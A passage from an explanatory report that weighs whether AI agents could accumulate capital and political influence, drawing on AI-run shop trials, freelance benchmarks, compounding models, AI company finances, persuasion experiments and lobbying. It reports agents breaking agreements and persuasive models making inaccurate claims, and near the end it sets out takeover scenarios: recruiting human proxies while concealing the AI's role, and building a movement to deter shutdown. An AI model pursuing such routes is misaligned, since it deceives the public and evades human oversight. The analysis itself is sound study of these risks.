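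Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for unusual requests. But it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it insisted that it was a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. The business became profitable, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Newer models were part of the reason, but Anthropic also credits changes to the set-up, including software for keeping customer records. Anthropic says it kept adjusting the system throughout, so the trial can't show how Claudius would have done if left alone.

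The Decoder reports that after the improvements the agent still made legal errors, was open to manipulation and tended to be too friendly to customers. Many of those customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent, so they were probably harder to deal with than most shoppers. But they were a captive market, and the shop needed no premises of its own.

People did the physical work in trials of this kind. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines or help with orders.

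### A shop with a lease

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco selling games, books and household goods. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. Luna wrote the job advertisements, interviewed candidates and hired staff, who take instructions through a messaging service. Luna also chooses the stock and sets the prices. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

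Luna's early mistakes were ordinary. It left the shop without a scheduled worker for a day, and it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Early revenue was about $2,000, a tiny fraction of the budget, although many new shops also start slowly. One of Andon Labs' founders said that Luna could do each necessary task individually, but that making a profit might need something more strategic.

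By June, Andon Labs was also running cafés, with a lead agent directing others that handled purchasing, customers and deliveries. Fortune (2026) reports that when a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made offers by itself. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another of the company's agents, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. That figure is before costs, and Mona lost money on one event it held for publicity.

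The trials in public shops show that an agent can hire people for work it can't do itself, which the ordinary-plan claim requires. But Andon Labs set up and backed the business in every trial. A landlord who rents a shop to a funded company isn't taking the risk of dealing with an unknown agent.

### Paid freelance projects

An agent without a backer could start by selling its own work online. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. People compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is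 at least as good.

The best rate rose from 2.5% (about 6 projects) in October 2025 to 16.1% (about 39) in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. METR's figures might lead a reader to expect a much higher rate, since a 50% horizon of 16 hours would cover more than half of these projects if it applied to them. Most of the work isn't software, and it is harder to satisfy a client's idea of a good logo than to pass an automatic test.

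Unsuccessful attempts cost very little, but an agent with a 16% success rate still has to identify which attempts succeeded before it can run a business. Suppose it does 100 jobs at $200 each, and 16 are good enough to sell. If a person paid $50 an hour spends half an hour checking each job, checking takes $2,500 of the $3,200 in sales. If nobody checks, 84 clients receive poor work, and their reviews put off later clients.

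Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that because the projects are well defined and self-contained, even a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession's work. In a real agency, someone also has to find the client, agree on what the client wants and deal with changes halfway through.

### What an agent could do for the bookkeeping firm

The evidence up to November 2026 supports different answers for different parts of the bookkeeping plan.

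| Part of the plan | Closest evidence | Can present agents do it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Find suppliers, set prices, advertise jobs | Project Vend and Andon Market | Yes, with some poor choices |
| Interview and hire staff | Andon Market and the cafés | Yes, at a small scale |
| Produce work that clients accept | Remote Labor Index | Sometimes, but someone has to check it |
| Refuse bad deals and follow the law | Project Vend | Not reliably |
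| Stay profitable for months | Project Vend's later phase | Only in a small office shop, with engineers adjusting the system |
| Choose which competitor to buy | METR's tests of judgement | No trial has come close |

Present agents can therefore start many of the early steps of an ordinary plan, but they haven't shown that they can build a large, profitable firm without people to correct them. Their financial results and their rate of acceptable work, both poor at first, improved within a year or so. But after a change of model, agents were still talked into bad deals and still made legal errors, and in the 2026 simulations the strongest models broke agreements themselves. These failures matter more as a firm grows, because its contracts get larger and more people have a reason to exploit it.

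## How small advantages compound, and what stops them

A bookkeeping firm that earns slightly more than its competitors can spend the extra on more copies, more staff or a rival's client list, and earn more again the following year. How long this kind of reinvestment takes to build a fortune depends on the growth rate:

**years = log(final amount ÷ starting amount) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth rate)**

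| Yearly growth | Years from $1 million to $1 billion | Years from $1 million to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 145 |
| 30% | 26 | 53 |
| Doubling | 10 | 20 |
| Tenfold | 3 | 6 |

People disagree about how long an unusual growth rate can last, not about the arithmetic of compounding. A firm that started at $1 million and grew tenfold every year would reach a trillion dollars in six years. If its growth fell to 10% a year after the first three years, it would need about 75 years in total. Even a trillion dollars is less than 1% of the world's yearly output, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts at $118 trillion.

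### How luck can concentrate wealth

Some firms become very large even when none is better run than the others. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Suppose 1,024 firms are each worth $1 million, and every year a coin toss decides whether each firm's value rises by half or falls by a third. After ten years the typical firm is worth $1 million again, because a rise and a fall cancel out. But on average one firm will have risen every year and be worth $58 million, and the top 1% of firms will hold about 14% of the total value. Someone who looked only at the largest firm might attribute its success to an unusually talented founder.

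Copies of one model could exploit this kind of luck. The owner of a typical firm ends up where she started, but the firms' average value is $2.2 million, since the winners gain more dollars than the losers lose. An operator who owned all 1,024 firms would get that average with little risk if the firms' luck were independent, but copies of one model share blind spots. The coin chosen for this example sets the average growth at 8.3% a year. At that rate, a million dollars takes 173 years to become a trillion.

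The yard-sale model shows that fair bets can also concentrate wealth. Two traders start with $100 each and repeatedly bet 20% of the poorer trader's money on a fair coin. After the first toss, one has $120 and the other has $80. If the poorer trader loses the next bet and wins the one after, she has $76.80, because she wins a smaller stake than she lost. She ends up with the same amount if she wins first. The richer trader risks a smaller fraction of his money, so the gap tends to widen until one of them has almost everything. The mathematician Bruce Boghosian and colleagues have shown that redistributing even a small share of wealth equally prevents this outcome.

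This process favours whoever is already rich. A new AI-run firm would be poorer than most of the banks, landlords and large suppliers it dealt with, so the process would be more likely to hurt it than help it. The model also leaves out that people usually trade because both sides gain.

When success attracts further success, early luck can matter more than later luck. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated these increasing returns with an urn that holds one red ball and one white. Each turn, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw changes red's share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth changes it by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The shares eventually settle, but they can do so at any value. In a version Arthur developed with two mathematicians, the leading colour's chance of gaining a ball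 can exceed its share, and then one colour takes over almost completely.

Suppose each new client asks three existing clients which of two bookkeeping firms they use, and joins the one that most of them name. A firm with 60% of existing clients wins about 65% of new ones, and a firm with 80% wins about 90%. Even if the two firms were equally good, their market shares would diverge, and the first few dozen clients would largely decide which one won. Increasing returns are weaker in real bookkeeping, because a client gains little from other people using the same bookkeeper. They are stronger in online marketplaces, where buyers go where the sellers are.

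### How long real advantages last

Differences in investment returns persist. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, studied twelve years of tax records covering the population of Norway. People who earned high returns in one year tended to earn them in others. Returns also rose with wealth. The yearly return before tax was 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th, partly because interest on debts greatly reduces returns for households with little wealth. Fagereng and colleagues attribute the persistence partly to risk and the size of people's holdings, and partly to financial knowledge and business talent.

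*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) found in Swedish records that wealthy households have higher expected returns mainly because they take more of the market risk that investors are normally compensated for, rather than because of talent. An AI without special skill could take the same risk, but so could anyone else with enough money to survive the losses.

A lasting advantage of ordinary size also compounds slowly. After fifty years, an investor who earns 7% a year will be 2.6 times as rich as an otherwise identical investor who earns 5%. A firm needs a much larger advantage, or a long series of new ones, to grow from a million dollars to a trillion within a human career.

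Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that the largest firms gained market share in six broad sectors of the US economy between 1982 and 2012. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to about 30%. They argue that the most productive firms win more of the market when customers can compare offers more easily or when technology gives large firms an advantage. These superstar firms also spend a smaller share of their income on wages, as an AI-run firm would.

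*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the largest 1% of US corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in the 2010s. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021) found that concentration had fallen in many local markets while it rose nationally, because a national chain that opens a branch can weaken a dominant local firm. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023), however, found that sales within a given industry and county had become more concentrated. None of these studies follows one firm's rise. The largest corporations of the 2010s were mostly different from those of the 1930s, so concentration can increase for a century without any one firm's advantage compounding for that long.

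### Where a strategy runs out of room

A skilled firm can run out of places to use its skill. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models this for investment funds. For example, a manager might beat the market by 10% a year with a very small fund, but lose one percentage point of that advantage for every $100 million under management. The yearly gain over the market would peak at $25 million, when the fund holds $500 million and beats the market by 5%. At $1 billion the advantage would be gone. In the model, outside investors keep adding money until they expect no extra return after fees, so even a very good manager eventually looks average to them.

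An AI trading with its own money could cap its fund at $500 million, but it would then need another use for the profits. A thousand such funds with unrelated strategies would together earn $25 billion a year. If the AI found no further strategies, its wealth would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, and reaching a trillion dollars would take 40 years.

In financial markets the limit has a fairly regular form, because a large order moves the price against the person placing it. According to the square-root law of market impact:

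**price change ≈ typical daily price change × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)**

The multiplier varies, but studies of many markets have found roughly this shape. Suppose a stock's price typically moves 2% a day, $100 million of the stock trades daily, and an agent correctly expects the price to rise 1%. The table ignores the cost of later selling the shares.

| Size of the purchase | How far it pushes up the price | Average extra cost | Profit |
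|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.13% | $8,700 |
| $25 million | 1% | 0.67% | $83,000 |
| $56 million | 1.5% | 1% | Nothing |

The agent profits most by buying $25 million of shares, since by then its own buying has pushed the price up by the whole 1%. An agent with ten times as much money can't make any more from this prediction. Splitting the order among a thousand copies doesn't help either, because together they buy the same number of shares.

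The Medallion fund, which the US firm Renaissance Technologies runs with computer models, shows how a limit on size can stop returns from compounding. Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At a steady 66%, a million dollars would have grown to about $6.7 trillion over those 31 years, but Medallion's actual trading profits were a little over $100 billion. Renaissance expected a larger fund to earn a lower rate of return, so it had bought out the outside investors by the mid-2000s and held the fund to around $10 billion by paying out profits that would otherwise have compounded.

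Firms can raise the limit by entering more markets, as Jane Street has done, although each move needs new customers and probably new skills.

### Imitators and rivals with the same model

Competitors can also copy what works. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 published methods of predicting which shares would do well. After publication, the methods' returns were 58% lower than in the data researchers had used to discover them. Returns were already 26% lower after those data ended but before publication, which suggests some of the original success was luck. Much of the remaining decline probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it.

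Imitation is especially easy when rivals can rent the same AI. Suppose human bookkeepers charge $200 for a tax return and an AI-run firm can prepare one at a cost of $20. While it is the only such firm, it can charge $190 and keep $170. Once a second firm rents the same model, each can take the other's clients by charging a little less, and the price falls towards $20. Clients then get nearly all of the benefit, as customers usually do with innovations. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

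A firm that moves early may keep some of its lead through its clients' trust or the records it has collected. It could also buy its imitators, unless competition regulators blocked the deals. The leading high-frequency traders have stayed ahead only by continuing to spend on speed.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two largest sellers of AI models are a current example of very fast commercial growth, although people direct both companies and the companies invent much of what they sell. Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. SEC rules require an audit of the annual figures in a prospectus, but not of the quarterly ones. The table combines annual figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) with quarterly figures from Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s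 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business.

| Period | Revenue | Compared with the previous period | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times | Loss of $3.0 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 times | Loss of $8.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026, unaudited | $4.7 billion | 2.3 times | Loss of $1.7 billion |
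| Second quarter of 2026, unaudited | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter of 2026, unaudited | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | Loss of $567 million |

Tenfold yearly growth is therefore possible for a real company, at least for two or three years. But Anthropic's growth slowed from the second quarter, when its pace would have multiplied revenue by 35 in a year, to the third, when its pace would multiply it by less than five. Even at the slower pace, its revenue would exceed the world's present economic output in about five years, so growth will have to slow much further. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives a 2028 revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion. That is less than two and a half times the company's run rate (its recent revenue converted to a yearly pace) at the end of October, which was $81 billion according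 to an unaudited figure in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

Anthropic paid for this growth with investors' money rather than reinvested profits. In 2025 it spent about $2.76 for every dollar of revenue, and only investors with a great deal of money could have covered those losses. By the third quarter of 2026 its spending had fallen to $1.03 per dollar of revenue. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held most of it. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 was mostly an accounting item. Anthropic owed notes that their holders could convert into its shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose as the shares became more valuable.

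Future spending is a more serious constraint. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, Anthropic had committed to spend about $901 billion, mostly on computing, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would total $68 billion over a year, which would not cover that year's commitments alone.

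OpenAI's figures are unaudited and come from press reports. Its revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024 and, going by PYMNTS's comparison with Anthropic, about $13 billion in 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports revenue of about $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the second, and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. People familiar with the company blamed a disappointing new model. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI still expects its revenue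 to triple in 2027, to $105 billion, and to use up another $40 billion in cash.

OpenAI had an early lead, earning nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic overtook it within months, helped by a popular coding tool. Business customers can switch models fairly easily, so Arthur's urn describes the AI market less well than it describes a marketplace or a social network.

Familiar forces slowed Anthropic too. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. It also had to buy expensive computing at short notice, and its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in one quarter, according to a broker's estimate in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). Meta, one of its largest customers, has been developing its own models and looking for ways to use fewer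 of Anthropic's. Anthropic estimates, according to Mint, that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI developers who trained their own models on its models' answers.

One detail of the share sale supports the ordinary-plan claim. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they have raised enormous sums from outside investors without giving up control. An AI that directed a firm through cooperative human founders could use the same arrangement, if it could first attract the investors.

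### Will capital matter more after AI replaces labour?

The writer Rudolf Laine argues that AI capable of replacing human labour would make capital more powerful. By capital he means factories, data centres and software as well as the money to buy them. He observes that exceptional talent is hard to buy today because rich people can't always recognise it, there is little of it, and the most talented people often care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin was better funded for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead.

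AI would remove most of these obstacles. Once an AI had been shown to do research well, anyone with enough computing power could run copies of it, and the copies would work on whatever their owner chose. Laine suggests that an investment fund could turn money into hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for human founders. People who now get ahead by selling their work would have nothing scarce to sell. He expects those who own a lot of capital when this happens to keep their advantage permanently, unless something redistributes it. He adds that large reductions in inequality have historically come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice.

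If he is right, an AI agent that starts with nothing is worse off than the bookkeeping story implies, because it would be competing with established owners who can run copies of the same AI on far more hardware. His argument better supports a version of the claim in which agents already manage the assets of a rich company or fund and gradually gain control of them.

One reply is that buying talent stops being an advantage when every investor can buy the same talent. If a hundred funds each launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups, they compete away one another's profits and earn similar returns. An owner with 1% of the world's capital who earns and saves at the same rate as everyone else still has 1% a century later. This would fit Laine's fear of a frozen society, but it gives no single owner extreme power.

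An AI might still increase its share of wealth by spending less than people do. Suppose all capital earns 5% a year, human owners spend two percentage points of that, and an AI with 1% of the world's capital reinvests everything. Its share would reach about 6.5% after a century and half after roughly 240 years. Persistent saving can therefore compound without superior skill, but slowly enough that governments would have many chances to tax the AI's wealth or take it away.

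The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a different objection in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). He doubts that owners who contribute nothing can keep control for long. He points to the landed aristocrats, who lost influence to merchants and industrialists even though they started with most of the wealth. Owners of AI-run firms would likewise depend on AI systems to manage property they no longer understood. On this view, Laine is right about the power of capital but too confident that its present owners will be the ones who use it.

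## Persuasion, lobbying and political allies at scale

A government could tax or seize an AI-run firm's wealth, so the firm would have good reason to seek influence over lawmakers. Enormous numbers of AI copies can write letters, study bills and talk to voters, but they can't increase the number of voters, the number of seats in a legislature or the time each legislator has.

### Experiments on persuasion

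*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a language model, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

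Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and using ten times as much computing power to train the model added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more. Training a small open model to pick its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a rich firm couldn't expect to keep this ability to itself. Accuracy fell, however, and about 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

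*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
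|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Chose the issues and did 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | Two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
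| AI | 6 models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 12.9 points |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed, the kind of advantage the ordinary-plan claim relies on. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and the researchers think the extra information accounts for much of its lead over people.

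In the last experiment, people talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. Because giving costs the listener money, this is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion against self-interest, but the sum was tiny.

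### How long it lasts, and who agrees to talk

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the conversation. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

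The participants had also signed up for a paid study. Suppose a campaign's agents contact a million people and one in a hundred agrees to talk. If each conversation shifts an opinion by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million is 0.13 points that day and about 0.02 points ten months later. Doubling the number who agree to talk would increase the average shift as much as doubling the AI's persuasiveness.

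Copies of an AI solve the problem of finding enough canvassers. A 14-minute conversation with every adult in a country with 50 million adults would occupy about 5,800 full-time canvassers for a year, or half a million copies for a day. But every adult would still have to agree to talk. The developer of a popular chatbot can start these conversations more easily, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

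Opponents can use the same tools. Each conversation in these experiments presented only one side, so the results don't show what happens when two equally persuasive systems try to persuade the same voter. Their effects might largely cancel out, and the campaign that reached more people would then have the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could also shift to the companies that build the systems, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents.

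### What lobbying buys

A lobbyist follows bills, finds the officials who can change them, supplies arguments and draft wording, and asks for meetings. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, legislators need electoral support and useful information about policy, and because their time is limited, they favour people who have something to offer in return.

Copies of an AI could read every bill in all fifty US states and draft an amendment to each one that affected the firm, but personal contacts are harder to copy. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimated the value of these contacts by studying lobbyists who had previously worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost a contact in power, and their revenue fell by 24% on average. The fall was immediate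 and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found the same sharp fall after unexpected departures, which makes other explanations less likely.

The remaining 76% of revenue may come from expertise, other contacts or both. An AI-run firm could hire former staff for their contacts, but it would have to replace them when the officials they knew left office.

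Donations can also make it easier to meet officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. According to a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, these were ordinary donors whom the offices didn't already know.

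The effect may not extend to every kind of request. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how city governments in five US states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors got better access. The two results are compatible because the law requires a city to answer a records request, while a congressional office can choose whom to meet.

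Changing the law also takes much more than a meeting. The political scientists Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked in 2003 why there was so little money in US politics if donations could buy policy. Campaigns for the 2000 elections cost about $3 billion, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion a year. In roughly three quarters of the studies they reviewed, donations had no clear effect on how legislators voted. They concluded that people donate mostly to take part in politics, not as an investment.

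If they were right, an AI-run firm could spend far more than donors do now and get little for it. But votes on finished bills are a narrow measure of influence. A donor may gain more when a committee drops a clause, and voting records don't show that change.

### The attention limit

Sending more messages doesn't give officials more time to read them. Suppose a legislator's staff spend 40 hours a week reading letters and treat every letter alike. The public sends 1,000 letters, and an AI-run firm adds its own.

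| Letters from the firm | Letters from a rival firm | Reading time per letter | Firm's share of reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 131 seconds | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 72 seconds | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 13 seconds | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 seconds | 48% |

The firm raises its share of the staff's attention tenfold by sending a hundred times as many letters, but that gain lasts only until a rival does the same. The public loses the most, as its share falls from 91% to 5%.

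Real staff would soon stop treating every letter alike. They might read only letters from known constituents, or rely on people they already trusted, which would make personal contacts more valuable. They could also have an AI summarise the letters. That would save reading time, but it wouldn't let a legislator with room for 20 meetings a week hold any more.

Something close to the table's last row happened in 2017. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, at about 50 cents each. A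 19-year-old student opposed to repeal had used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

The Commission repealed the rules that December, as it had proposed before the comments arrived, so there is little sign that either flood of comments changed the decision, but the fake ones made it harder to find out what real people thought. Today's language models could word every comment differently, which would make fakes harder to detect, but the comments would still compete for the same officials' attention.

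### AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules and got most of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, their venture capital firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Public First wanted stricter rules and received money from Anthropic. People ran both networks, so their results are evidence of what political spending alone can achieve, not of what AI agents can do.

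The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and The Straits Times' *US midterms*, both published shortly after the vote.

| Spender | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won, many in safe seats |
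| Fairshake, funded by the crypto industry | $166 million | Spent $64 million against an Ohio Senate candidate who won |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Spent $205 million in Texas, where his Senate candidate lost |
| Opponents of a wealth tax in California | Raised more than $375 million | The tax looked likely to fail after they outspent its supporters 250 to 1 |

The success rates don't measure how many votes the money changed, because donors often back candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it thought advertising would do more to make candidates known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that a candidate in one Montana primary won by 30 points with $877,000 of advertising from a super PAC that Brockman had funded. But the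 side that spends more can lose even in a primary. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost his although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

Campaign spending had less effect in some better-known contests. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

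A group can back the winning candidate and still not get the policy it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Money may be more useful for stopping laws. NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent can block or weaken a federal bill much more easily than supporters can pass it, because the bill has to pass both the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. This helps an AI-run firm that can already trade and buy property under existing law, which mostly needs legislators to leave the law alone. Such a firm could also afford to try, since the two AI networks together spent about $117 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

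### Whether a few human proxies would be enough

An AI might not have to persuade millions of voters if it could recruit a few people who would seek power on its behalf. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay by a writer who thinks a superintelligence would have faster routes, makes the case in four steps:

1. People such as Lenin and Napoleon have taken over countries by human means.
2. An AI could choose ambitious people and help them do the same.
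3. Most of them would fail, so the AI would back many and move its support to those who made progress.
4. It could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did.

The essay predicts that the heads of AI companies will be the first targets. They already tend to think well of what they have built, and their products reach almost a billion people. A friend of the writer objected that power works like an efficient market, in which others notice and push back against anyone who gains an advantage. The writer replied that dictators have taken power in troubled times and kept it for life.

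Backing more proxies raises both the chance that one succeeds and the chance that the AI is discovered. Suppose each proxy has a one-in-1,000 chance of gaining great power and a one-in-100 chance of exposing the AI. With 50 proxies, the chance of at least one success is 5%, and the chance of at least one exposure is 39%. With 1,000 proxies, the chance of success rises to 63%, but exposure is almost certain. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that proxies are independent, which real ones wouldn't be, since several might compete for the same office. The AI could lower the risk of exposure by hiding its role from the proxies, but people who don't know whom they are working for have less reason to obey.

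The persuasion experiments offer only limited support for the idea that a slight advantage is enough. The AI had a modest advantage over champion debaters, but most of its effect on opinions faded within months, and a proxy would have to stay loyal for years while taking serious risks. The essay cites people who have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence, but acknowledges that they are probably more mentally ill than average. Even if there are many such people, they may not be well placed to run a government. One of the essay's readers added that cult leaders such as Charles Manson controlled people through drugs and social pressure as well as words.

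Powerful proxies also have less freedom than their titles suggest. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future and intended to give the same again, but dropped the plan when the company's employees protested. An AI that had won over a company's president would still have to deal with the staff, the board and the investors.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that can't yet safely seize physical power, so it first builds a popular movement, with different messages for devoted believers, practical supporters and opportunists. Anyone trying to shut the AI down would then have to confront a large number of voters. The essay calls the scenario very uncertain and says it relies heavily on there being one dominant AI, a condition it rates at two out of ten at present. If there were several comparable AIs, each could build a movement, and they would compete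 for the same followers.

An AI-run firm could avoid much of this risk by finding allies who know that an AI runs it. A mayor whose town depends on the firm for jobs may defend it without being deceived or swayed by unusually clever arguments. But the mayor wants the firm to provide jobs, not to rule the town, and would have good reason to turn against it if it tried to put itself beyond the reach of the law.

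## Legal and financial identity as a gate on owning capital

Under current law, an AI-run firm can pay lobbyists, staff and suppliers only from an account that belongs to a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons. An AI agent isn't, so it can't own a server, a building or the money in a bank account, even if it decides how to use them.

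### Who answers for an agent's acts

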